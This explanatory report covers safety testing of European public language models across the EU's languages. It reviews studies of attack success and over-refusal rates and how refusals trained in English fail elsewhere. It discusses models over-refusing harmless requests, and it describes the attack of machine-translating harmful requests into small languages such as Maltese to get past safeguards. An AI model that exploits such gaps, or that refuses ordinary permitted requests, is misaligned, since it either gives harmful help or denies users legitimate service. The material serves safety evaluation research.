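# Safety testing of European public language models in Europe's many languages

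## European public models and the languages they promise to serve

A language model is a computer program trained on a very large body of text to predict which word or piece of a word comes next. With further training it can answer questions, summarise documents and translate. A European public model is one built by public institutions or funded mostly with public money. Its builders usually publish the weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts, so others can download and run the model. In safety testing, researchers check how a model responds to requests for help with something harmful. They have to repeat these tests in many languages, because builders promise that most European public models will serve all 24 official languages of the European Union, and that some will also serve regional languages such as Catalan, Basque and Galician.

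The 24 languages are the EU's official languages, set by law. A citizen may write to an EU body in any of them and has a right to a reply in the same language, as Ellinides pointed out in *Empowering Europe with Language Data for European AI* (2026), a talk for the Commission's translation department. Commercial developers have promised less. *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024) lists the claims of five companies, collected in August 2024. OpenAI and Google claimed 22 of the 24 languages for ChatGPT and Gemini, all except Irish and Maltese. Mistral named seven, Meta six and Anthropic three. Those lists are old now, but the paper also reports difficulty in finding out what "support" for a language entailed, which is a problem with public models too.

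### The models

One of the newest is *Prelude 9B*, released in 2026 by OpenEuroLLM, a consortium that the EU co-funds. Prelude has 9.1 billion parameters, or weights, and learned from about 10 trillion tokens, the word pieces in which such models read and write. English, mathematics and program code made up 80% of that text, and all other languages made up the other 20%. The consortium trained the model on Leonardo, a supercomputer in Bologna. Leonardo is one of four European public machines on which the project has more than 10 million hours of processor time, according to OpenEuroLLM (2025).

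OpenEuroLLM has published two counts of Prelude's languages. The announcement gives 35, while the project page, *Prelude 9B*, gives 36, "covering all official and co-official EU languages", which should include Catalan, Basque and Galician. The model card, the technical description that goes with the download, also gives 36 and includes English, so the 35 probably leaves English out. The training data has 41 language codes because some languages come in variants, such as the two written forms of Norwegian.

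Universities in Lisbon, Paris, Edinburgh and elsewhere developed EuroLLM with several companies, and EU research funds paid for it. It comes in sizes of 1.7, 9 and 22 billion parameters. The European Open Source AI Index's *EuroLLM* entry dates the largest to December 2025. The technical report for that version, *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), lists all the model's languages, which are the 24 official EU languages and 11 others, including Catalan and Galician but not Basque.

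The Commission has also built a model, the EU Institutional LLM, which its translation department announced on 16 July 2026, according to Slator (2026), a news site for the language industry. The department's engineers started from Mixtral 8x7B, an open model by the French company Mistral AI, and continued its training on Euramis, the EU institutions' archive of professional translations. The archive goes back to 1996 and holds 2 billion sentences, by Ellinides's count. The model covers the 24 official EU languages, and the Commission already uses it to summarise documents. Its licence is permissive, but only legal entities based in the EU can get access, so individual volunteers and universities outside the EU cannot download it to test it.

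EUROPA has not been built yet. It is planned as an open model in all 24 official EU languages, and the competition its builders won called for more than 400 billion parameters. The European Commission announced its choice of the consortium, led by the Italian company Domyn, on 19 June 2026 (*Commission selects EUROPA consortium as the winner*, 2026), not in July, as Slator reported.

Switzerland is outside the EU but has one of the best-known public models, Apertus. Two federal universities, EPFL and ETH Zurich, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, presented the first version on 2 September 2025 (*Apertus*, 2025) and followed it with Apertus 1.5 on 24 July 2026 (ETH Zurich, EPFL and CSCS, 2026). The builders advertise training on more than 1,000 languages, by far the widest claim of all (Swiss AI Initiative, *Open weights, open data, open science*).

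Other models began in a single country. *Teuken-7B-Base & Teuken-7B-Instruct* (2024) describes an early one from the German project OpenGPT-X. The model was meant to serve the official EU languages, and 41.7% of its training text was English. The Latvian company Tilde built TildeOpen with Commission funding and released it in autumn 2025, according to its announcement on Slator. In Spain, the Barcelona Supercomputing Center developed ALIA, which has 40 billion parameters.

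| Model | Builder | Parameters | Release | Languages promised | Versions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prelude 9B | OpenEuroLLM consortium | 9.1 billion | 2026 | 36, with English | Base only |
| EuroLLM-22B | European universities and companies | 22.6 billion | December 2025 | 24 official, 11 others | Base and instruction-tuned |
| EU Institutional LLM | European Commission | about 47 billion | July 2026 | 24 official | Base and instruction-tuned |
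| Apertus | ETH Zurich, EPFL, CSCS | 8 and 70 billion | September 2025; version 1.5 in July 2026 | more than 1,000 | Base and instruction-tuned |
| TildeOpen | Tilde | 30 billion | Autumn 2025 | 34, without Greek | Base only |
| Teuken-7B | OpenGPT-X | 7 billion | 2024 | 24 official | Base and instruction-tuned |
| EUROPA | Consortium under Domyn | over 400 billion | Planned | 24 official | None yet |

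Listing a language as supported is weak evidence that a model works well in it. The model card *TildeOpen 30b* lists 34 languages, including every official EU language except Greek. On a translated multiple-choice test of general knowledge, TildeOpen answered 50.9% of the questions correctly in Greek and between 54% and 57% in each of the 19 other languages, so the omission measurably hurt its performance. Irish and Maltese are both on the list, but Tilde reports no score in either on any of the card's five benchmarks, so readers have only the company's word that the model works in them. The benchmarks test knowledge and grammar, and such tests are much easier to find in many languages than safety tests.

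### Base models, safeguards and refusals

The last column of the table matters a good deal to a tester because base and instruction-tuned models respond differently to questions. A base model only continues text. Given "The capital of France is", it writes "Paris". OpenEuroLLM checked Prelude during training with four unfinished sentences like this in each of the 36 languages, using each language's own fairy-tale opening in place of "Once upon a time". Given "How do I get red wine out of a tablecloth?", a base model may write another question, as if continuing a list. An instruction-tuned model has had further training on requests and good answers, and would suggest something like salt and cold water.

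A safeguard is anything that stops a model from giving harmful help. Developers can train a safeguard into the model or add one around it, such as a filter that blocks a reply explaining how to get into a neighbour's locked shed. A refusal is an answer in which the model declines to help, such as "I can't help you open a shed that isn't yours." Over-refusal is refusing a harmless request, as when a model won't explain how to kill weeds because the question contains the word "kill". The attack success rate is the share of harmful test requests that receive a harmful answer. If a model helps with 4 out of 50 requests for help with breaking into sheds, the rate is 8%. A lower rate is safer, but a model that refused everything would score zero and be useless, so the rate means little without a figure for over-refusal.

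Models normally learn to refuse requests in later training. Prelude has not had that training, so it has no refusals to test in Maltese. OpenEuroLLM warns against using it as a chatbot without further training and safety measures, and promises an instruction-tuned version within weeks. TildeOpen is in the same position. Where later training has taken place, English tends to dominate it. The dataset used to turn EuroLLM-22B into an assistant has about 10.6 million examples, of which 60% are in English, 20% are code, mathematics and science, and 20% cover all the other languages together.

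### How much text each language has

Researchers sort languages by resource level, meaning how much digital text a language has. A convenient measure is a language's share of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages that many developers use for training data. Kanepajs and colleagues call a language high-resource if it makes up more than 1% of the archive, medium-resource between 0.1% and 1%, and low-resource below 0.1%. The shares given below for official languages are those they took from Common Crawl in 2024. The shares for regional languages come from the September 2025 crawl. Vaughan (2025) listed them in *Web Languages Needing Review by Native Speakers* for the foundation that runs the archive.

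| Band | Official languages, share in % (2024) | Regional languages, share in % (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| High (over 1%) | English 43.8, German 5.3, Spanish 4.6, French 4.2, Italian 2.6, Portuguese 2.1, Dutch 1.8, Polish 1.8, Czech 1.03 | none |
| Medium (0.1% to 1%) | Swedish 0.68, Romanian 0.58, Hungarian 0.56, Greek 0.56, Danish 0.45, Slovak 0.40, Finnish 0.35, Bulgarian 0.30, Croatian 0.21, Slovenian 0.161, Lithuanian 0.155, Estonian 0.129 | Catalan 0.174 |
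| Low (under 0.1%) | Latvian 0.088, Irish 0.0069, Maltese 0.0044 | Basque 0.031, Galician 0.028 |

Vaughan's list also has newer figures for ten of the official languages, none of which had changed band. Estonian had fallen to 0.117%, Slovenian to 0.126% and Maltese to 0.0036%. Catalan, which has no official status in the EU, had more text than Lithuanian, Slovenian or Estonian. Sardinian has no figure because the software that labels the pages cannot recognise the language.

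Languages in the low band vary widely in how much text they have. Latvian just misses the medium band, while Maltese has about 1/10,000 as much text in the archive as English. A result for "low-resource languages" that rests on Latvian alone is therefore weak evidence about Maltese or Irish. The bands also do not follow the number of speakers. Estonian has fewer native speakers in the EU than Latvian but is one band higher.

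To explain why it built a model, the European Commission says that Latvian makes up 0.09% of "the total dataset", Irish 0.07% and Maltese 0.03%. That dataset is Common Crawl, a public web archive, and not the Commission's own training text, which has at least a billion tokens for each low-resource language. The Latvian figure matches Common Crawl's count, but the Irish figure is ten times too high and the Maltese figure seven or eight times too high. A misplaced decimal point would explain the Irish error exactly and the Maltese error roughly. All three languages belong in the low band either way, but repeating the Commission's figures makes Irish and Maltese look far better represented than they are.

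Some researchers call Polish and Czech low-resource, usually because they are comparing them with English or using a stricter list. The EuroLLM developers, for instance, treated only German, Spanish, French and Italian as high-resource when they gathered web text in languages other than English. By share of Common Crawl, Polish is clearly high-resource, while Czech is so close to the threshold that an ordinary year's change could move it below. A finding of weak safeguards in "low-resource" Polish may be sound, but it can't be assumed to hold for Maltese, which has a few hundred times less text.

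A language's share of Common Crawl is also only a stand-in for how much of it a particular model was trained on. Kanepajs and colleagues admit that their cut-offs need validation and that nobody has properly worked out how a language's share of the archive relates to its share of training data. The link may be looser for public models, since their builders deliberately favour small languages. Tilde gave every language equal weight in the first and last of its three training phases, and the Commission has decades of law translated into Maltese. Such weighting and data should help a model understand and write a language, but they do not by themselves teach it to refuse harmful requests.

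Weak safety in a small language can be exploited by people who do not speak it. Latvian, Irish and Maltese are the first languages of only about 2.2 million people in the EU, out of more than 420 million whose first language is an official one, but anyone who wants harmful help can use machine translation to put a request into Maltese and translate the answer back. Kanepajs and colleagues suggest that a model with lower safety standards in some languages could breach the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which forbids discrimination on grounds of language. This argument is strongest for the Commission's own model, because the Charter binds EU institutions directly and private developers at most indirectly.

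### As safe in Maltese as in English

Suppose a ministry in Valletta wants to use an instruction-tuned public model for its help desk and asks a tester whether the model is as safe in Maltese as in English. The obvious test is to translate a list of harmful requests, send both versions to the model and compare the attack success rates, but equal rates would not be enough to show that the model is equally safe in both languages.

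The Maltese requests have to be as harmful as the English ones, and machine translation does not guarantee this. In the study by Kanepajs and colleagues, a Latvian speaker checked 19 harmful prompts that one model had answered and found that 2 had become harmless in translation. The Maltese set should also include harmful requests that people in Malta might really make and that no English list will contain. A Maltese speaker, or a program whose verdicts Maltese speakers have checked, then has to read the answers and separate refusals from confused replies. A model that misunderstands a request or replies with nonsense gives no harmful help, but this is not evidence of a safeguard, and the protection will disappear once the next version handles Maltese better. The test should also include harmless requests, such as how to kill weeds, because a model could match its English attack success rate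 by refusing harmless requests in Maltese along with harmful ones.

To show that the model is as safe in Maltese, a tester would have to decide beforehand how large a gap the ministry would accept, and then send enough requests in both languages to rule out a larger one. Finding no difference between two small samples would not be enough, because samples that small can miss a real difference.

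## How much weaker safeguards are in Europe's smaller languages

The first tests found a wide gap between English and languages with little available text. In *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models*, Deng, Zhang and colleagues (2023) sent 315 harmful requests to two OpenAI models. GPT-4 gave unsafe answers to about 1% of them in English, 3.6% in three other high-resource languages and 10.2% in three low-resource ones. Only two of the ten languages tested, English and Italian, are official EU languages, so the result suggests a risk for Europe's smaller languages but doesn't measure it.

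### Five models in the 24 official languages

Kanepajs and colleagues made that measurement in 2024 on GPT-4o, Mistral Large 2, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. They randomly drew 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests from OR-Bench, an English test set for studying over-refusal. The harmless requests are ones that a cautious model might mistake for harmful. They used Google Translate to translate all 200 into the other 23 official EU languages, which gave 4,800 answers per model.

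GPT-4o mini, a smaller OpenAI model, then labelled each answer "accepted", "rejected" or "unclear". Accepted answers stayed on topic and answered the request, while rejected ones refused or tried to dissuade the user. Unclear answers were nonsensical, misunderstood the request or contained nothing usable. The attack success rate is the share of harmful requests that received an accepted answer.

To find out whether that rate rises as a language's share of Common Crawl falls, the researchers fitted a logistic regression, a standard method for yes-or-no outcomes, to each model's answers:

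$$P(\text{accepted}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\beta_0 + \beta_1 X)}}$$

Here X is the logarithm of the language's share. β₀ sets the general level and β₁ the slope, so a negative β₁ means the model accepts more harmful requests in languages with less text. The p-value in the table below, adjusted for the number of tests, is the probability of a slope at least that steep if a language's share made no difference. The two average rates come from the linear regressions that the paper also reports.

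| Model | Slope β₁ for harmful requests | p-value | Harmful requests accepted, average | Harmless requests refused, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 2 | −0.19 | below 0.001 | 8.7% | 39% |
| GPT-4o | −0.15 | below 0.001 | 7.1% | 37% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | +0.06 | 0.37 | 4.3% | 55% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.4% | 89% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | −0.10 | 0.37 | 1.1% | 71% |

Mistral Large 2 and GPT-4o accepted harmful requests more often in languages with less text. The other three models showed no significant slope.

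A slope of −0.15 is easier to understand as a change in the odds, which are the number of accepted requests for each one not accepted. The size of that change depends on the base of the logarithm, which the paper does not give but which can be worked out from its results. The logistic and linear regressions must give the same average acceptance rate for each model, and they do if X is the natural logarithm of the share in percent. With base 10, the averages differ by 0.2 points for GPT-4o and 0.3 for Mistral, more than rounding can explain.

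With a natural logarithm, a share 100 times smaller lowers X by about 4.6. That multiplies the odds of acceptance by e^(0.15 × 4.6), or 2.0, for GPT-4o and by e^(0.19 × 4.6), or 2.4, for Mistral Large 2. From English to Maltese, the fitted curve rises from 3.6% to 13% for GPT-4o and from 3.7% to 18% for Mistral. All four percentages come from the fitted curves rather than from counts of answers.

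The curves also depend heavily on English at one end and Irish and Maltese at the other, which together account for about two-thirds of the variance in X. The slopes are therefore weak evidence for comparing languages in between, such as Danish and Slovenian. The logistic regression treats a model's 2,400 answers to harmful requests as independent, although they come from the same 100 requests in 24 languages. The linear regression is more conservative because it uses a single acceptance rate for each language, and both of its slopes are still significant (p = 0.011 for GPT-4o and 0.001 for Mistral).

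For Claude and Gemini, the lack of a significant slope is weak evidence of equal safety. Claude accepted only about 26 of its 2,400 harmful requests and Gemini about 34. Their slopes of −0.10 would mean that the odds of accepting a harmful request are 1.6 times as high in a language with a hundredfold smaller share, but with so few accepted requests, the test could not distinguish an effect of that size from chance. Llama accepted more, about 104, and its slope was slightly positive.

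Over-refusal showed no pattern by language in any of the five models, but it differed greatly between models. Claude and Gemini accepted the fewest harmful requests, but they also refused 71% and 89% of the harmless ones, so some of their safety probably came from refusing anything that looked suspicious.

### Mistranslated requests and garbled answers

Machine translation alone could produce a gap like this. If a harmful request becomes harmless in translation, the model rightly answers it, but the classifier may still count the answer as a successful attack. Such errors should be most common in the smaller languages, where machine translation is usually worst.

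Mistranslation can turn a harmful prompt into a harmless one. A Latvian speaker found two such prompts among 19 accepted ones. One of the originals asked how to take advantage of marginalised groups in business. The Latvian version asked how to make use of those groups' advantages, and GPT-4o replied with advice on hiring a diverse workforce. Kanepajs and colleagues concede that such errors could invalidate a borderline result.

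Mistranslations are probably too rare to explain the whole slope. In a separate run of 256 harmful requests in Latvian, GPT-4o accepted 19, or 7.4%. Without the two mistranslated ones the rate is 6.6%, still well above the 3.6% on the fitted curve for English. In Maltese, about 7 in 10 accepted requests would have to be mistranslations to bring the fitted rate down to the English one. That seems unlikely, but no Maltese or Irish speaker checked the prompts.

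Garbled answers are harder to deal with because they can push the attack success rate either way. A model with poor Maltese may produce a page of instructions that looks harmful but would help nobody. The "unclear" group removes plain nonsense, but an answer only had to be on topic to count as accepted, so fluent instructions that do not work count as much as ones that do. This inflates the rate in small languages, while poor comprehension of the requests lowers it.

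In *Red-Teaming Large Language Models in Low-Resource African Languages* (2026), the attack success rate for GPT-4o mini was 18% in English and 41% in Yoruba, a Nigerian language. For Aya 101, an older model, the rate was 35 points lower in Yoruba than in English. The paper attributes this lower rate to the model's poor comprehension of Yoruba, which scored 0.28 out of 1, rather than to better safeguards.

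Newer tests are designed to separate safety from language quality. *AfriGuard* (2026), a safety project for African languages, grades the two separately, and an incoherent answer does not automatically count as safe. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) covers 12 languages and reports both the attack success rate and language consistency, the share of answers in the language of the request. The 2024 study of the official languages reports neither comprehension nor language consistency, so its rates for Irish and Maltese could be too high or too low.

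### Differences among large languages

Safeguards also differ between German and French, where a shortage of text cannot be the explanation. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) tested 39 models in English, German, Spanish, French and Italian, all high-resource languages. Their test set, M-ALERT, has 15,000 requests in each language. For each request, they used the machine translation that software rated best out of several, and people checked a sample. Llama Guard 3, a guard model (a smaller model trained to label requests or answers as safe or unsafe), labelled the answers.

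The table shows five of the ten models that the paper examines closely. The figures are percentages of answers labelled safe, so higher is better here. The last column gives the share of requests whose answers got the same label in all five languages.

| Model | English | German | Spanish | French | Italian | Same label in all five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 99.0 | 99.1 | 99.4 | 98.8 | 93.8 |
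| Llama 3 8B | 97.8 | 97.4 | 95.9 | 96.8 | 95.5 | 89.4 |
| QwQ 32B | 97.6 | 97.1 | 97.9 | 98.3 | 98.1 | 89.4 |
| Mistral Small | 93.5 | 95.7 | 96.9 | 96.8 | 96.7 | 87.7 |
| Aya 23 8B | 68.8 | 66.6 | 64.4 | 67.3 | 63.4 | 44.7 |

English was the least safe language for Llama 3.1 and Mistral Small, so a model's main language is not always its best protected one. The gaps between languages were much wider on some topics. Llama 3.1 gave safe answers to 55% of the propaganda requests in English and 97% in German. Llama 3 safely answered every request about tax crime in English, but only 68% in Italian.

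Some responses labeled unsafe pose no serious danger. One propaganda request was for a fake news article about Donald Trump. Llama 3.1 refused in German, but in English it wrote that Trump had declared himself the greatest burger connoisseur of all time, which counted as unsafe.

The 100% that Friedrich and colleagues argue one might expect in the last column is too strict a standard. Their argument is that a model has no obvious reason to treat the same request differently in another language. But they let the models choose words partly at random, so the same request sent twice in English could also get two different labels. The matching rate does not separate this chance variation from an effect of language.

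In the table, QwQ's answers have the same label in all five languages for 89.4% of requests, which is the rate expected if its failures in each language were independent. A request that got an unsafe answer in German was hardly more likely than any other to get one in French. A tester who tried only the requests that break such a model in English would miss most of its failures in other languages.

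### Closed models since 2025

Developers have replaced nearly all of these models. In most published comparisons of closed models, which users can reach only through the developer's service, the gap between languages is now small, but few of these comparisons include a small European language.

The most direct evidence comes from *ROK-FORTRESS* (Lee, Maurya and colleagues, 2026), a study by Scale AI and the Korea AI Safety Institute that repeated the 2023 test, with the same 315 requests in the same ten languages, on 13 models. The paper dates all of them to 2025 and 2026, although Llama 3.1 is from 2024. The 13 models gave unsafe answers 24.5% of the time in the low-resource languages (Bengali, Swahili and Javanese) and 22.2% in the high-resource ones, a gap of 2.3 percentage points.

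| Model | Gap, low-resource minus high-resource, in points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | +17.4 |
| EXAONE 3.5 7.8B | +9.4 |
| Mistral Large 3 | +8.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +2.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | +0.7 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | −0.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | −0.3 |
| o4-mini | −0.5 |
| Llama 4 | −1.1 |
| Qwen 3, Kimi K2 | −1.5 each |

Mistral Large 3, EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B account for the whole average gap, and the mean gap for the other ten models is about zero. These three models all have downloadable weights, as most European public models do. EXAONE 3.5 and Llama 3.1 8B are small, but Mistral Large 3 is large and recent, and it comes from a European company whose previous large model had the steepest slope in the 2024 study.

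The paper reports a gap within one point of zero for all the leading models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, but its own figure for Gemini 3 Pro contradicts this. It also marks the gap of −1.5 for Qwen 3 as statistically significant but not the gap of 17.4 for Llama 3.1 8B, so its significance marks are a poor guide.

It is also unclear whether the 13 models received only plain requests. The paper reports 81,900 answers, exactly two for each request in each language from each model. The 2023 study also used every request twice, once plainly and once with a jailbreak, text meant to get round a model's safeguards, and it found that language mattered much less with the jailbreak. If Lee and colleagues pooled both versions, the gap between languages for plain requests could be larger than their figures suggest. Pooling would also help explain why their unsafe rates are so much higher than GPT-4's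 were in 2023.

Their main experiment, which compared English with Korean, points in the same direction. Across 14 models, harm scores were about 10 points lower in Korean. Most of the requests used jailbreak tactics. When the researchers removed these tactics, the closed models were still slightly safer in Korean, but the open models were less safe in Korean than in English. Ordinary users would send plain requests, so a test made up only of elaborate attacks can miss a weakness in open models.

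Developers also publish safety results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models, but these seldom let readers compare languages. For Claude Opus 4.1, Anthropic ran an abridged set of single-request tests in English only, according to the *Claude 4 1 System Card*. Later cards cover seven languages: English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian. *Section 8*, an outside summary of the Claude Mythos Preview card, reports that 97.8% of the model's answers were harmless overall, with minimal differences between the seven languages.

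Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 (1 September 2026) covers 16 areas of the company's usage policy in the same seven languages. Without added instructions, the model gave harmless answers to 94.7% of harmful requests and refused no harmless ones. On the company's own website, where standing instructions guide the model, it gave harmless answers to 99.5% of harmful requests and refused 0.3% of harmless ones. The section on these tests combines the results for all seven languages. If each language has equal weight, one that scored 10 points worse than the other six would lower the combined figure by only 1.4 points, which a reader could easily attribute to something else.

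French is the only official EU language besides English in that set, and Italian is the only one in the repeat of the 2023 test. Neither includes Latvian, Irish or Maltese. If a model's safeguards hold in Swahili and Javanese, they may well hold in Maltese too, but this is an argument by analogy, and the 2024 study found its highest fitted rates in the languages that these newer tests leave out.

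Reviews of the field still describe a large gap between languages. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (August 2026) reports that vulnerabilities increase significantly in low-resource languages, citing among other evidence a 79% success rate for attacks on GPT-4 in such languages, against less than 15% in high-resource ones. But GPT-4 dates from 2023, and official exercises have also used older models. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers ten languages but only Mistral Large and Gemma 2. Conclusions from such models are out of date for GPT-5.2 or Claude Opus 4.5, but may still apply to a public model with far less safety training.

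### Open models since 2025

Open models are the closer comparison for European public models, and among them the gap between languages has not closed. In October 2026, *How I Aligned Your Model* (Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag, 2026) tested eight open models, including three versions of the Swiss public model Apertus. It took 200 direct harmful requests from HarmBench, an English test set, and produced versions in 60 languages. It also took 500 requests that were more elaborate from WildGuardMix, another English set, and produced versions in 44 languages. A model judge, which is a general language model instructed to grade another model's answers, decided which answers were harmful.

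The table gives attack success rates in percent for the original English requests and for their translations, averaged over languages. The last column gives the over-refusal rate on harmless requests with similar wording, first for HarmBench and then for WildGuardMix.

| Model | HarmBench, English | HarmBench, translated | WildGuardMix, English | WildGuardMix, translated | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
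| Qwen3.5 27B | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.3 | 3.5 / 17.0 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 31.8 / 45.1 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.5 | 4.2 | 0.8 | 3.2 | 3.2 / 7.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 13.0 | 5.3 | 6.7 | 5.6 | 7.7 / 12.8 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B | 0.0 | 13.7 | 2.8 | 10.7 | 4.6 / 6.1 |
| Apertus 8B (2025) | 8.5 | 10.1 | 4.3 | 10.5 | 10.2 / 12.2 |
| Apertus 70B (2025) | 8.5 | 13.0 | 3.2 | 14.2 | 5.3 / 7.5 |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 0.0 | 1.9 | 0.7 | 2.8 | 25.1 / 29.6 |

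Olmo, from the American institute Ai2, is the clearest example of why testing in English alone is not enough. It gave no harmful answers to the 200 English HarmBench requests but answered 13.7% of the translated ones harmfully. On WildGuardMix, translated requests drew harmful answers about 2.4 times as often as English ones from Apertus 8B and 4.4 times as often from Apertus 70B. The larger Apertus was safer than the smaller one in English but less safe in translation. Llama 3.3 was least safe in English on both sets, so an English score alone would have made it look less safe than it was in other languages.

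Part of these differences may come from rewording. The English columns use the original requests, while the translated columns use requests built from templates, in which the researchers' software replaced the harmful terms with others of the same kind. Small gaps on HarmBench are also uncertain because the English figure is based on 200 requests, so the difference between 8.5% and 10.1% for Apertus 8B is about three requests.

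Mistranslation is a less likely explanation here. Safety experts who were native or fluent speakers rated samples in 11 languages and agreed with 91% of the "harmful" labels, so roughly one request in ten may not have been harmful. Answers to such requests probably didn't often count as successful attacks, because Qwen3.5 answered more than 96% of the harmless requests in the HarmBench set but had an attack success rate of 0.4% on the translated harmful requests.

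The experts agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels, so the measured over-refusal rates are probably too high, but the differences between models are still large. GPT-OSS kept its attack success rate at or below 0.5% everywhere but refused between a third and nearly half of the requests labelled harmless. Qwen3.5 was as safe on HarmBench and made few unnecessary refusals, so an open model can have strong safeguards in many languages without refusing many harmless requests that sound dangerous.

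On translated requests, the attack success rate fell from 10.1% for the first 8B version of Apertus to 1.9% for Apertus 1.5 on HarmBench, and from 10.5% to 2.8% on WildGuardMix. Refusals of harmless requests more than doubled, to between 25% and 30%. For a public help desk, that could mean turning away people with ordinary questions about medicines or weedkiller. These figures are averages, and an average over dozens of languages can hide poor protection in a small one.

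## Why refusals trained in English fail in other languages, and how training can repair them

A model is first trained on text in many languages, which teaches it what harmful requests mean but not to refuse them. It learns to refuse later, from harmful requests paired with refusals and often from preference training, which compares two answers to the same request and makes the better one more likely. Most of the data in these later stages is usually in English, so the model learns to refuse mainly in English.

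A model processes a request in layers, each of which produces long lists of numbers called activations. For refusal training in English to carry over to Maltese, the activations for a harmful Maltese request must resemble those for harmful English requests, and they must then trigger a refusal. If the activations are not similar, the model cannot connect the request with its English training, which is a recognition failure. If they mark the request as harmful but the model answers anyway, that is an action failure. Builders need to know which failure they face, because a recognition failure may require much more Maltese text, while a few Maltese examples might correct an action failure.

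### Harm detected but not refused

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) make the case for action failures in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, published in June. They tested three small open models in 23 languages, sorted by the same Common Crawl cut-offs as Kanepajs and colleagues used. Each language had 572 harmful and 500 harmless requests, machine-translated from English. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests each model refused.

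| Model | 10 high-resource languages | 7 medium-resource languages | 6 low-resource languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 |

The low-resource languages were Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba. Greek was the only official EU language outside the high-resource group. The refusal rate in Greek was lower than in English by 3.5 points for Gemma, 12.9 for Qwen and 17.5 for Llama. The model judge counted garbled and irrelevant replies as failures to refuse, so an average refusal rate of 43.9% does not mean the models gave harmful help in the other 56.1% of cases.

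Aziz and colleagues compared the models' average activations for harmful and harmless requests in the ten high-resource languages. They used the difference to calculate a harmfulness score for any request in any language. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful request scored higher than a randomly chosen harmless one more than 85% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. This was true even in several languages where the model seldom refused.

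Harmful requests scored lower overall in the low-resource languages, though. As an invented example, suppose a model refuses requests that score above 7. In English, harmful requests score about 9 and harmless ones about 2. In Khmer, they score about 5 and 1. The score still separates the two kinds of request in Khmer, but few harmful ones score above 7.

The proposed remedy resets the cut-off for refusing a request. A small classifier, trained on the high-resource languages and adjusted with 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples in the target language, labels each request as harmful or harmless. As the model writes its answer, the method shifts its activations towards refusal if the label is harmful and away from refusal if it is harmless, without changing the model's weights. In the six low-resource languages, the average refusal rate rose from 43.9% to 67.2% for harmful requests and from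 9.9% to 12.7% for harmless ones.

The local examples were essential for Llama, as the gap between its two refusal rates grew from 26.6 to 41.5 points with them but shrank to 19.0 without them. Qwen's remaining failures are harder to attribute to a badly placed cut-off, because the classifier had correctly flagged 68% of the harmful requests that Qwen still did not refuse. The method had shifted the activations for those flagged requests without causing a refusal.

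This method requires access to a model's activations, which downloadable weights provide. Sixty-four examples are few enough for a handful of Maltese speakers to write and check. But the paper includes no test of the method in any EU language.

### Evidence that recognition weakens too

That study took its harmless requests from a collection of everyday instructions. In *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, Balani and Panda (2026) object that such requests differ from harmful ones in wording and topic as well as in harm, so a score could separate the two without measuring harm. They trained a classifier on Qwen2.5 7B's activations for English requests and tested it in nine other languages. With everyday harmless requests, it ranked a harmful request above a harmless one at least 97.7% of the time in every language.

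They then switched to XSTest, an English set whose harmless requests are worded like harmful ones. A question about killing weeds, for example, resembles one about killing a neighbour's dog. The figure stayed at 99% in French and Spanish but fell to 79% in Swahili and Telugu and to 56% in Amharic, little better than guessing. A second model, Aya Expanse 8B, gave similar results.

Despite these results, the models may still recognise harm in Amharic. The classifier learned only from English, so the information might be there in a form it could not detect. Translation errors could also have affected the results, because the difference between two XSTest requests can depend on one word. The researchers used a small translation model and checked its work by translating back into English and comparing the spelling, which can miss a single wrong word.

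The way models split text into tokens may also contribute. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, attributes the failures to refusals being tied to English token sequences. Balani and Panda found that Qwen needed about eight tokens in Telugu for each word of the English original. When they controlled for both token counts and translation quality, a language's resource level no longer had a statistically significant effect. With only nine languages, they could not separate these causes.

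*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that the internal signal for refusal works across languages, but that harmful and harmless requests are often poorly separated outside English. Ivanova (2026), in *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?*, built on this by testing a larger Qwen model in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik, which are closer to Europe's smaller languages. The model failed to refuse 4.9% of harmful requests in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. Adding the English refusal signal to the activations reduced the failure rate to 1% in Belarusian, but only to 41% in Bashkir and 43% in Tajik. The activations for harmful and harmless requests also overlapped far more in Bashkir and Tajik than in Belarusian.

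*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) also reports only weak links between requests in low-resource languages and the activations associated with safety in English, though it describes its evidence as correlational.

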